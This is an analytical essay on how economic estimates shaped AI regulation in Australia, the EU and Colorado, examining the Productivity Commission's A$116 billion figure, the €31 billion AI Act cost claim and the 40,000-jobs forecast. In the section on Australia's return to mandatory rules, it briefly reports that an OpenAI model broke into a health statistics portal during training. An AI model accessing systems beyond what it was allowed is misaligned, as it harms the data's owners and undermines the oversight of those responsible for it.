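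OpenAI adopted the figure and hired one of its promoters, Kate Pounder, to handle its relations with Australian policymakers. Pounder had been chief executive of the Tech Council when it launched the 2023 report. Uri Gal, a professor of information systems, pointed out the hiring in the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025), but he objected mainly to how fast the estimate assumed AI would be adopted. He noted that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for less than 5% of working hours.

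The Commission's A$116 billion measures how much larger the economy would be in a single year, after ten years of accumulated gains, because it equals 4.3% of one year's output (A$2.67 trillion in 2023–24). The Commission described it as extra GDP "over the next decade", which sounds like a ten-year total, and Information Age and Treasury officials repeated similar wording. If the gain grew in equal steps, the ten-year total would be about A$640 billion.

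Both figures are therefore annual, but OpenAI's is for 2030 and assumes fast adoption of one kind of AI. The Commission's is for about 2035, covers AI generally, and is close to the lowest gain the Commission thought likely. Reaching the same gain five years earlier would take much faster growth, so neither estimate confirms the other even though they nearly match.

### How the Commission reached A$116 billion

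The Productivity Commission reviewed seven studies, whose estimates of the ten-year gain in multifactor productivity (the Australian term for total factor productivity) ranged from 0.5% to 13%. It then took the lowest estimate, Acemoglu's, and changed two inputs. The Commission started from 0.53% instead of the 0.66% given earlier because it included Acemoglu's reduction for tasks that are hard to learn. That reduction lowers the average labour saving from 27% to 21.5%.

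| | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | 20% |
| Share of that work profitable to automate | 23% | 70% |
| Share of all work affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain on affected work | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Total factor productivity gain in ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The Commission first raised the share of exposed tasks for which AI would be profitable from Acemoglu's 23% to 70%. This is the average of two assumptions. Half of adoption would use systems built for a single firm, which would be profitable for 50% of exposed tasks as computing costs fell. The other half would use ready-made products, profitable for 90% of tasks. The 90% comes from the same study of computer vision as Acemoglu's 23%, which found that 88% of tasks would be worth automating if one system could serve the whole United States. The Commission also compared the price of a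 chatbot subscription, about A$40 a month, with the value of each 1% increase in an average worker's productivity, A$150.

The second change was to count savings on capital. Acemoglu assumed that AI saves only labour, so that fewer people work in the same factory. The Commission thought that AI would often save equipment and space as well, for example when eight programmers with eight laptops do work that used to take ten programmers with ten laptops. Uses that save both labour and capital gain the full 21.5%, while those that save only labour gain 11.4%, because labour receives 53% of income in Australia. The Commission again assumed an even split between the two kinds of use, which gives an average gain of 16.4%.

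Multiplying 14% by 16.4% gives the 2.3%. Dividing that by labour's 53% share gives a 4.3% rise in labour productivity over the decade. The division accounts for the extra investment that higher productivity attracts. If population, employment and working hours stay at current levels, GDP also rises by 4.3%, or A$116 billion, about A$4,400 per person.

Most of the difference comes from profitability, which triples the result, while the capital savings add about two-fifths. Neither of the two even splits is based on data. The same calculation would give about A$83 billion if every firm built its own system and about A$149 billion if every firm bought a ready-made one. The Commission called its figure a "back of the envelope estimate" with "considerable uncertainty about the precise magnitude", and calculated that a productivity gain of 0.5% would be worth only A$26 billion.

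The Commission still considered a gain of at least 2.3% likely, because most of the other estimates were higher. It set aside the two lowest, Acemoglu's and a European one that used the same assumption about profitability. That seems reasonable, because prices from 2022 are a poor guide to a decade of adoption, and the Commission noted that most of the evidence on time saved came from earlier, weaker models.

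### What the guardrails would have cost

The A$116 billion is the estimated benefit of AI, and dropping the guardrails could account for only part of it, if any. The final report acknowledges that the Commission could not directly estimate the effect of its AI reforms, and presents the figure as a benchmark. *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan*, a news report from the day of the plan's release, was less careful, saying that a pause could prevent the stifling of "a potential $116 billion boost". The guardrails would have cost that much only if they had stopped businesses from gaining anything from AI.

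The Commission could have used its own formula to estimate how the guardrails would affect GDP. Each percentage point off the 70% profitability figure lowers annual GDP by about A$1.7 billion, so the Commission would have needed to estimate how many points the guardrails would take off. The guardrails could even raise that figure, since the Commission wrote that consistent regulation can promote trust and make businesses more willing to adopt AI.

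The Commission instead offered evidence that regulation can do harm. It cited studies linking Europe's data-protection law to lower investment and fewer new apps. It also quoted Australian companies and an industry association, which described a "wait-and-see" effect on investment. MYOB, which makes accounting software, wanted to know the guardrails' status, timetable and definitions. Montu, a healthcare company, feared overreach but said that a lack of clear rules also creates risks. Much of this is a complaint about indecision, which the government could have ended by either finishing the rules or dropping them. Australian businesses seemed to be adopting AI more slowly than those abroad, but the Commission was unsure how much of this was due to policy.

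The additional cost of complying with the guardrails also depends on what organisations already do. According to submissions to the Commission, larger organisations already followed similar practices. Their additional cost might therefore have been small, but the Commission did not estimate it for other organisations.

### The argument from existing law

The Productivity Commission had a stronger argument that doesn't depend on a forecast. Most of the harms people fear from AI, such as fraud and discrimination, are already illegal, though AI makes them easier or more common. The Commission wanted each agency to check its own laws for gaps and fill them, where possible, with rules that apply to any technology. Its model was a 2024 law that made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. It thought the government should regulate AI specifically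 only if such rules could not work, much as it sets design standards for cars.

On this view, the guardrails had three faults. They took no account of existing law on high-risk uses, although the medical devices regulator, for example, already imposed similar requirements. They could have classed ordinary chatbots as high-risk regardless of what people used them for. They also regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, without directly preventing harm. These objections do not depend on the growth estimate and would apply equally if AI were worth A$26 billion a year.

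ADM+S, a research centre that studies automated decision-making, defended the guardrails. It argued that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that applying existing laws to them is "extremely difficult", and that an overarching law would make those laws enforceable. The Commission replied that this was true of some laws but not all, and that the gap reviews were needed to find out which. Trade unions wanted a dedicated AI act as well as protection from job losses, and other supporters said the technology was moving too fast to wait.

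The Human Technology Institute proposed a quick review to guide reforms to the most important existing laws while work on the guardrails continued. The Commission objected that rules designed before the reviews were finished might duplicate or conflict with other laws. That is a fair point about drafting, but the reviews were to cover most of civil and criminal law, and the Commission gave no deadline beyond "as soon as possible". The longer the reviews took, the more waiting for them would amount to having no new rules.

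### The copyright exception

The interim report also raised a change to copyright law that AI companies wanted. Under Australian law, a developer needs permission to copy protected works when training a model. The Commission asked for views on a "text and data mining" exception, which would remove that requirement if the use was fair. Microsoft supported an exception, and the chair of the Tech Council called the existing law a barrier to training and hosting models in Australia.

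Hundreds of submissions followed, many from writers, musicians and publishers who expected to lose income. The day after the interim report, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, had said that the government had no plans to change copyright law. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, confirms that the government later ruled out the exception. In its final report, the Productivity Commission called an exception premature and recommended watching the market for three years.

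The creative industries were well organised in opposing the copyright exception, but so were the unions that wanted an AI act, and the unions lost. Organised opposition therefore does not fully explain why the growth argument succeeded against the act but failed to secure the exception. The economic case for the exception was also weaker. The Commission found no modelling of its effect in Australia, and described a British estimate of £0.8 to £1.8 billion in extra investment as very modest. It expected most of Australia's gains to come from using AI, wherever companies trained it, so the A$116 billion estimate had little relevance to copyright. In both cases the government left the law as it was, which is usually easier than changing it.

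AI companies kept pressing, with Anthropic saying its investment would depend on certainty about copyright, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese answered in July 2026 that anything less than artists' control over their work was "theft", according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*.

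### An independent adviser on industry's side

Business groups, including the Business Council of Australia and Amazon, also wanted to delay mandatory rules. But nobody with a stake in AI paid for the Commission's inquiry, and the only interests its commissioners declared were a university post and a government review. The Commission based its estimate mostly on academic studies, starting with the best-known sceptic's work, and declined to back the copyright exception. Someone could therefore oppose the guardrails without a financial conflict of interest, and showing that a company had one would not refute the argument against them.

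The Commission's brief is a better explanation. Chalmers had asked for reforms that would raise productivity, and an inquiry into that will focus more on lost output than on prevented harm. Money does help explain which figures people hear. In its blueprint, OpenAI asked for tax incentives, training and data centres, not for an end to the guardrails, and a large figure helps the case for all three. Later in 2025, the company funded another report with a higher estimate of up to A$142 billion a year, according to Information Age's *OpenAI spruiks $142b AI opportunity for Australia*.

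The Commission's independent estimate seems to have carried more weight inside government than OpenAI's. Treasury's *FOI 4044* (2025), a set of documents released under freedom-of-information law, includes a brief for Chalmers's meeting with OpenAI that September. In it, officials mentioned the company's blueprint but quoted the Commission's A$116 billion instead of OpenAI's A$115 billion. They also warned that some estimates of AI's effect on productivity were up to 30 times higher than others.

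It is less clear whether the A$116 billion estimate changed the decision. The plan closely matched the Commission's advice, and ministers justified it partly by the economic opportunity. But Ayres had already replaced Husic as industry minister, and Britain had put off its own AI bill without a similar recommendation. The advice probably made the guardrails easier to drop. Its argument rested mainly on existing law, and the estimate added urgency.

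### The return of mandatory rules

The pause lasted less than a year. On 15 July 2026 the government announced mandatory national standards for AI, to become law in early 2027. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, gave the first details, which mostly concerned the electricity and water that large data centres use and artists' control over their work. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the shift significant. The government published a list of consumer safety priorities five days after the announcement, and in August the House of Representatives passed a resolution setting up a joint committee on AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

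Chalmers now used the growth argument to support rules. In his Australian Financial Review article *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution* (1 September 2026), he cited new Treasury analysis that was very optimistic about AI and productivity, and said the standards would give businesses "the confidence to invest".

That month OpenAI told the government that one of its models had broken into a health statistics portal during training in June. It sent the message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for companies developing the most advanced models, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). These companies will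 have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. The unions welcomed the plan in ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*.

The new safeguards are narrower than the 2024 guardrails, which would have covered high-risk uses across the economy. They also followed a review of a specific failure, which is close to the order the Commission recommended. But they are AI-specific rules, and the government adopted them only ten weeks after its treasurer described AI as perhaps the biggest economic transformation of our lifetime.

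## Cost estimates and the delay of the EU AI Act

Australia's Productivity Commission advised against mandatory guardrails without estimating their cost. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, did publish a cost estimate when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or a university place. In July 2021, an American think tank used the Commission's research to put the cost at €31 billion, about thirteen times the figure implied by the assumptions in that research. The EU still adopted the Act in 2024, but in July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, it postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

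### What the Commission's researchers costed

The Commission hired the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to estimate compliance costs. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) used the example of an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks needed to meet five requirements, estimated how long each task would take, and priced staff time at €32 an hour. They then added the cost of outside services and extra staff.

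| Requirement | Yearly cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17.2% of the €170,000. A firm would pay the full amount only if it did none of this work already, and most developers check that their products are accurate whether or not the law requires it. Renda and colleagues assumed that existing practice could save a firm at most half the cost, and that industries used to handling data would start closest to that limit. By 2025 the average saving would be 36%, leaving a cost of €18,629 per system. They also assumed that 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk. Developers would pay first, but would pass on part of the cost to business customers and end users.

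Renda and colleagues separately estimated the cost of a quality management system, which is a firm's set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. A firm with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and get its first AI product certified, and then €71,400 a year. A firm upgrading an existing system would pay €118,000 to €175,000 at the start. These figures came largely from interviews with one specialist in medical software at Philips, though six of the 11 respondents to a workshop survey thought them the most realistic.

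The study may also have underestimated some costs. It left out legal advice and the income firms lose while waiting for certification, and most experts at the workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. The Commission nevertheless used a lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It reasoned that competent developers would pay for robustness and accuracy anyway, and that human oversight was a cost to the customer. On that basis, it expected high-risk rules to cost suppliers €100 to €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for checks.

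### From 17% to €31 billion

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The Center for Data Innovation, which published the report, is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington.

The calculation can be reconstructed from the higher of two market forecasts that Renda and colleagues used. That forecast puts total AI spending in the EU at €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion. CEPS inferred the same calculation in its reply that September, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), and raised two objections. First, the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems. Second,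 even for those systems, few firms would pay the full 17%, because most already do some of the required work.

The table below reworks the five-year cost, in billions of euros, using the same spending forecast throughout.

| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Firms do none of the work already | Firms do some of it already |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the Center's total) | 31.3 | 24.2 |
| 35% | 11.0 | 8.5 |
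| 15% | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 10% (CEPS's assumption) | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the high-risk share, which changes the result tenfold, while existing practice changes it by a factor of only 1.3. The 35% row comes from the Center's own report, which classed sectors with about 35% of economic value as high-risk, including education, health and finance. Even that share gives only €11 billion. CEPS thought 35% was far too high because the Act covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who is admitted, but not every other use of AI in a school.

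DataGuidance, a news service for compliance professionals, also omitted the limit to high-risk systems in a headline that gave the cost as 17% of total AI investment. The estimates also depend on the choice of market forecast. With the lower forecast, the Center's method gives €13.6 billion and CEPS's gives €1 billion, although Renda and colleagues considered the higher forecast more likely.

The near-20% fall in investment seems to be the same cost expressed another way. ITIF (2021), in its summary of the report, says the analysis leaves out "unquantifiable costs" such as deterring investment in start-ups, so the figure probably doesn't come from a model of how investors would react. If companies kept their AI budgets fixed and paid 17.2% extra on everything, they could buy about 15% less AI. The Center's cost and investment figures also cannot both be fully right, because if investment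 fell by a fifth, companies would have fewer systems to bring into compliance and the cost would drop to about €25 billion.

### The Center's reply

The calculation would be mistaken whoever had made it, but ITIF's corporate supporters have included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell AI in Europe. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) told readers to look at the think tank's board before trusting its numbers. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* called the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist", and also criticised the Commission's costing.

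In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended the figure, saying it accounted for quality management systems and that the debate depended on how many AI systems would be high-risk. Commission staff answered that they had left quality management systems out because most companies making AI already had them, and that including them would be "misleading".

Mueller's first point does not fit the arithmetic, because the 17.2% excludes quality management and already produces €31.3 billion. But he found a real weakness in the official estimate. On CEPS's assumptions, Europe would spend enough between 2021 and 2025 to pay for about 107,000 high-risk systems. If a different firm made each one, and none had a quality management system, the initial cost of setting up quality management alone would be €21 to €35 billion. That is far-fetched, because many firms make several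 products and medical device makers already have quality management systems. But even if it were true of only one high-risk system in ten, the cost would be €2 to €3.5 billion, about as much as all five requirements together.

Renda and colleagues avoided this problem in their overall total by assuming that every high-risk system would go through a cheaper, one-off examination costing €16,800 to €23,000. With those examinations included, their estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €4.4 billion. This total is fairer to compare with the Center's €31 billion than €2.4 billion is, but it is still only a seventh as large.

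CEPS was also too harsh about another of the Center's figures, a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business. It said the Center had probably added the €330,000 set-up cost to the €71,400 yearly cost. But Renda and colleagues had done the same sum, and gave €264,400 to €401,450 as the first-year cost for a firm with 100 employees and no quality management system. The Center's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller), wrongly generalised the figure to a "typical" small or mid-sized firm that "deploys" a high-risk system. A firm that buys a certified product does not pay these costs directly.

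Nobody can check either total against what companies spent, because the high-risk requirements did not apply in any of the years the totals covered. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, and the Center counted costs from 2021.

### From the cost of one law to competitiveness

The Act entered into force in August 2024 despite the €31 billion estimate. Legislators added an exemption for systems that fall into a high-risk category but pose no significant risk, which reduced the share of AI that the rules cover. The two estimates had differed most on this share, but companies and governments had many other reasons to want a narrower definition of high-risk AI.

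A month later Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness*, a report the Commission had requested. Draghi treated the AI Act as one of many digital rules and did not base his argument on the €31 billion figure. He relied partly on surveys, reporting that more than 60% of EU companies saw regulation as an obstacle to investment and that 55% of smaller firms called regulation and paperwork their greatest challenge. He also cited research on the costs of European data-protection law. The surveys are good evidence of what businesses dislike, but they do not measure what any particular law costs. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk stage of the AI Act until its drawbacks were clearer.

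In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI company Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules but did not estimate what the rules would cost. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

Less than five months later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data, cybersecurity and AI. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) cites Draghi for the claim that the "accumulation of rules" had sometimes harmed competitiveness. This argument is harder to test than the Center's because it includes no calculation. The Center had multiplied a few numbers to reach €31 billion, so CEPS could show where the estimate went wrong.

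### What the Omnibus changed and what it would save

The Commission first proposed linking the high-risk rules to the arrival of technical standards and other guidance, with a final deadline in case these never came. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Requirements for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

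The Omnibus also let all small and medium-sized firms use simpler quality management, an option that the original Act gave only to the smallest. Of the costs that CEPS and the Center disputed in 2021, quality management is the one the EU most clearly tried to reduce. But the Omnibus also tightened the law by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

The European Commission (2025) said the whole package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm, found a total of up to €6.055 billion in the supporting documents. Both figures include savings from the changes to data and cybersecurity rules. For the AI rules, eeNews Europe reported that simpler documentation would save small and mid-sized companies €225 million a year. This is about 15% of what Renda and colleagues had expected high-risk rules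 to cost the whole EU in 2025. The Commission also advertised savings of €150 billion a year from digital "business wallets", but the wallets were a separate proposal and have little to do with AI.

The Commission estimates savings by counting the spending that companies would avoid. It had little evidence on the AI Act because most of the rules did not yet apply, so it surveyed companies that had pledged to follow some of them early. It received 44 responses in the second half of September 2025, nearly half of them from large companies, and let respondents choose which sections to answer. Such a small sample can show which tasks firms find expensive, but it is a weak basis for estimating costs across the EU. Companies that want a rule relaxed also have a reason to give high figures. However, these volunteers may have been better prepared than most companies, and so may have had lower costs.

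### Benefits missing from the calculation

Avoided spending is a gross figure, like the compliance costs in the 2021 study. It leaves out losses such as those to applicants whom an untested recruitment tool wrongly rejects. Renda and colleagues described such harms at length, including discrimination and faulty decisions about public services, but did not put a monetary value on preventing them.

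In 2026 the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the Omnibus's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and said that other effects could outweigh the savings. It warned that the changes could create new legal uncertainty and that looser rules might strengthen the foreign companies that already dominate many digital markets. It also criticised the Commission for proposing the package without a full impact assessment, although the original Act had received one.

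Non-governmental organisations and trade unions told the Commission that changing the Act could weaken people's protection from AI. Consumer groups also argued on economic grounds that delaying the Act would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Firms that had prepared for August 2026 had already spent the money, while less careful competitors could now postpone doing so.

In 2020 the European Parliament's research service estimated that common EU rules on the ethics of AI, instead of separate national ones, could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The GDP gain is more than nine times the Center's €31 billion cost estimate, and it depends at least as heavily on assumptions, here about trust and a single market. The study played little visible part in the argument over the delay. Its comparison with separate national rules is still useful, because the cost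 studies compared the Act with having no AI laws at all. Companies selling across Europe might have paid more if member states had written 27 different laws instead.

### Why the deadlines moved

The EU officially attributes the delay to late supporting work. Technical standards turn legal terms such as "robust" into tests engineers can run, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for finishing these standards, and many governments were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that these delays risked "a significant increase in implementation costs" and that keeping the original date was not justified. Parliament also emphasised standards when negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

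The Commission's consultations support this explanation. Among companies developing AI, 77.5% named the lack of standards and guidance as their main difficulty with the Act. When the Commission asked smaller firms separately, 30% mentioned uncertainty about which rules applied to them, 18% access to standards or guidance, and only 12% a lack of resources. Unfinished rules also create costs, since a company without a standard may pay lawyers to guess what the law requires and then pay again when the standard is published. The 2021 estimates did not include these costs.

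However, late standards do not fully explain the timing, because they were already behind schedule in July 2025, when the Commission was still ruling out a pause. Governments were also putting pressure on the Commission. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June, and in October the leaders of all the member states asked the Commission to "swiftly bring forward" more simplification, including of digital rules. The United States also wanted looser rules. Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in August President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

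The missing standards would probably have forced some delay or temporary guidance even without this pressure. Politics better explains why the Commission reversed its position within months, and why the Omnibus also relaxed duties that did not depend on standards, such as the requirement that companies ensure their staff understand AI. The €31 billion estimate is a less likely cause. It was four years old by then, CEPS had publicly rebutted it, and the EU had adopted the Act anyway. It may have helped spread the belief that the Act was expensive, but European leaders could cite newer and broader complaints, and legislators justified the new dates without estimating the Act's total cost.

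## Colorado's AI law and the forecast of 40,000 lost jobs

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, which followed the EU in setting stricter rules for high-risk uses. On 20 August 2025 the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, assumed a 1% rise in costs and forecast that the law could cost the state roughly 40,000 jobs in 2030. Lawmakers met the next day and soon postponed the law, and in May 2026 they replaced it before it had taken effect. Colorado's governor had been asking for changes since he signed the law, so the forecast may have been less decisive than its timing suggests.

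### What SB 24-205 required

The law applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person. The National Law Review lists eight areas for these decisions: education, employment, financial services, government services, healthcare, housing, insurance and legal services. The law would have covered software that screened job applicants, but not software that recommended films.

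The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required developers and deployers (businesses that use such a system) to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in a system's decisions. Developers also had to give deployers the information needed to assess a system, and report discrimination risks to the attorney general. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and review each system every year. They also had to tell people when AI was a substantial factor in a decision about them, let them correct wrong data and, where feasible, let them appeal to a human.

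Only the attorney general could enforce the law. The Colorado General Assembly's (2024) fiscal note on the original bill listed a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation. Insurers and banks counted as compliant if they were already subject to certain other rules on their use of AI.

### The institute and its funders

Business and community leaders founded the institute in 2010, according to its fundraising page, *Common Sense Institute Colorado*. The institute describes itself as non-partisan and as a leading voice for free enterprise. Grantable's *Common Sense Institute*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $4.7 million in grants from 38 funders between 2020 and 2025. The largest funder, the Adolph Coors Foundation, gave $1.4 million. None of the 25 largest funders is a technology company. However, some of the money came through donor-advised funds, which do not have to name the original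 donors, and the filings do not cover gifts that companies make directly.

The AI study names no client, so there is no evidence that it was commissioned. But the Common Sense Institute has long-standing ties to business groups. According to one of its press releases, it once partnered with the state's bankers' and realtors' associations to produce economic studies. In a testimonial on the institute's website, Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, credits one of its studies with helping to stop a family-leave bill in 2019. Furman later sat on the group that drafted the AI law's replacement.

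### From 328 lost jobs to 30,359

*Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) models the law's effects on developers and deployers separately. Its main results for 2030 differ by a factor of more than 100.

| What the institute assumed | Fewer jobs in 2030 | Lost GDP in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| New venture capital falls by 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| New venture capital falls by 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
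| Growth of the whole technology sector falls by 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Spending on human-resources technology rises by 10% | 1,480 | $171 million |
| Production costs in six industries rise by 1% | about 40,000 | over $4 billion |

The venture capital estimates are based on research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018. Young and colleagues expected Colorado's GDP to grow by $28 billion in 2026. At $10,426 of venture capital per $1 million of GDP, that growth would bring in $292 million of venture capital, and a 17% fall would reduce this by about $50 million. They estimated that this reduction would eliminate at least 328 jobs. They called a 39.6% fall, which would eliminate 764 jobs, "more likely".

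This method is cautious in one respect, because Young and colleagues applied the European percentages only to the venture capital that would come with new growth. Colorado's economy produces roughly $550 billion a year, so the same ratio implies about $5.7 billion of venture capital in total. A 17% fall in that total would be nearly $1 billion, about twenty times the loss they used for 2026.

The estimate of 30,359 has much weaker support. Young and colleagues called the lost venture capital "just the tip of the iceberg". They took the 39.6% drop in the money European firms raised in an average venture deal, rounded it to 40%, and applied it to the growth of Colorado's entire technology sector, which they put at 20% of the state's GDP. But a start-up that raises 40% less does not necessarily grow 40% less, and most established technology companies do not depend on venture capital. Many of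 the sector's products also fell outside the law, including spam filters and photo editors, which the same study gives as examples of exempt products.

The Progressive Policy Institute, another think tank that warned against the law, counted more than 20,000 jobs added in Colorado's internet and software industries since 2019. The forecast loss is larger, but it also includes jobs in other industries that depend on technology firms.

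Young and colleagues included the 30,359 figure in their key findings but left out the 328 and 764 figures. They also listed a loss of $8.9 billion in personal income, but in the body of the study that figure is the loss in business sales, and the loss in personal income is $4.1 billion.

### The assumed 1%

For deployers, Young and colleagues assumed a 1% increase in production costs in finance, real estate, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services. They did not measure this increase or derive it from the law's requirements. They said they chose 1% because they wanted to be conservative, had little data and much uncertainty, and wanted to show that even a minimal cost could do significant damage.

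A lack of data is a good reason to test several values, but not a reason to choose 1% over 0.1%. Someone might run the model to show that a small cost does damage, but that purpose is not evidence of how large the cost would be. Calling 1% conservative also requires some idea of what compliance would cost.

In the same study, Young and colleagues give a partial answer by estimating what the law would cost employers who use AI in hiring, promotion and other personnel decisions. They used figures from the research firm Gartner that companies spend $2,810 per employee on human resources, or about 1.5% of operating expenses, and that technology accounts for 8.4% of that human-resources spending. They assumed the law would raise spending on human-resources technology by 5% to 10%, which comes to $49.7 million to $99.4 million across the state.

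The upper estimate is about 0.013% of an average company's operating expenses (10% of 8.4% of 1.5%). The 1% that Young and colleagues applied to the six industries is about 80 times as large. Costs in these industries would have been higher than 0.013% because the law covered more than personnel decisions. A lender, for example, would also have had to assess the software that scores its borrowers. But Young and colleagues do not explain why costs would have been 80 times as high.

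The human-resources estimate is partly guesswork. Young and colleagues wrote that the true increase was unknown, and linked the 10% figure to Eloundou and colleagues' finding that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of workers. That finding measures workers' exposure to language models, not how much more a company would spend on software to comply with a law.

The forecast shows healthcare losing just over 13,300 jobs in 2030, real estate 11,000, finance nearly 10,000, insurance nearly 2,600, education 1,440 and legal services 1,000. Two-thirds of these losses come from healthcare, finance and insurance. Yet SB 24-205 exempted many organisations in these three industries, as the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. The exemptions were conditional and their limits were unclear, so an exempt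 bank might still have paid lawyers to confirm its status, but that is a much smaller expense than a 1% rise in the costs of a whole industry.

### What the regional economic model adds

In REMI, the model that Young and colleagues used, higher production costs make Colorado firms less competitive, so they lose business to other states and employ fewer people. Their suppliers then sell less, and workers who lose income spend less in local shops. In another exercise, Young and colleagues assumed that about 780 fewer AI jobs would be added, equal to 5% of the 15,583 AI vacancies advertised in 2024. In REMI, this led to a loss of 2,734 jobs across the economy, or about 3.5 for each AI job not added.

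Such knock-on effects are real, and a regional model is a reasonable way to estimate them. But any error in the starting assumption seems to change this model's results almost in proportion. The 39.6% fall in venture capital is 2.33 times the 17% fall, and the corresponding results, 764 and 328, have the same ratio. If the same held for the six industries, the model would forecast about 4,000 lost jobs from a 0.1% cost increase and about 80,000 from a 2% increase.

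The result also depends on how modelers represent the effects of regulation. Young and colleagues tried a version of a Florida study by the James Madison Institute, which assumed that AI regulation would lower productivity by 1%. In that version, Colorado gained jobs in the early years, because less productive firms needed more workers to produce the same amount, and lost jobs later. Compliance could also create some jobs, since the costs Young and colleagues list include training, audits, compliance officers and lawyers. They entered the human-resources costs only as a higher cost of doing business, although much of that money would pay people in Colorado.

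A forecast loss of nearly $7 billion in economic output circulates alongside the 40,000 lost jobs. Output is close to total sales, and counts goods and services that businesses sell to one another as well as final products. The forecast loss of GDP, which avoids this double counting, is a little over $4 billion.

These are all gross losses, with none of the law's benefits subtracted. Young and colleagues acknowledged that they had mostly left out effects on consumers, but said residents would "surely" bear costs too. They did not estimate the value to a tenant or job applicant of avoiding an unfair rejection. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, urged lawmakers to keep the law because it protects people from such rejections.

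### Whether the European evidence transfers

The research on GDPR is the strongest evidence in the study. In a 2018 working paper, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology firms before and after the law took effect in May 2018. The comparison helps to separate the law's effect from changes in the world economy, which would affect both groups. They found that the number of European deals fell by at least 17% relative to American deals, and the average amount raised per deal fell by up to 39.6%.

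The two percentages can both be true, because one measures the number of deals and the other the amount raised per deal, though Young and colleagues treated them as alternative scenarios. If there are 17% fewer deals and each raises 39.6% less, total investment falls by about half. This is probably why ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2018), which cites the same working paper, reports a drop of "more than 50 percent".

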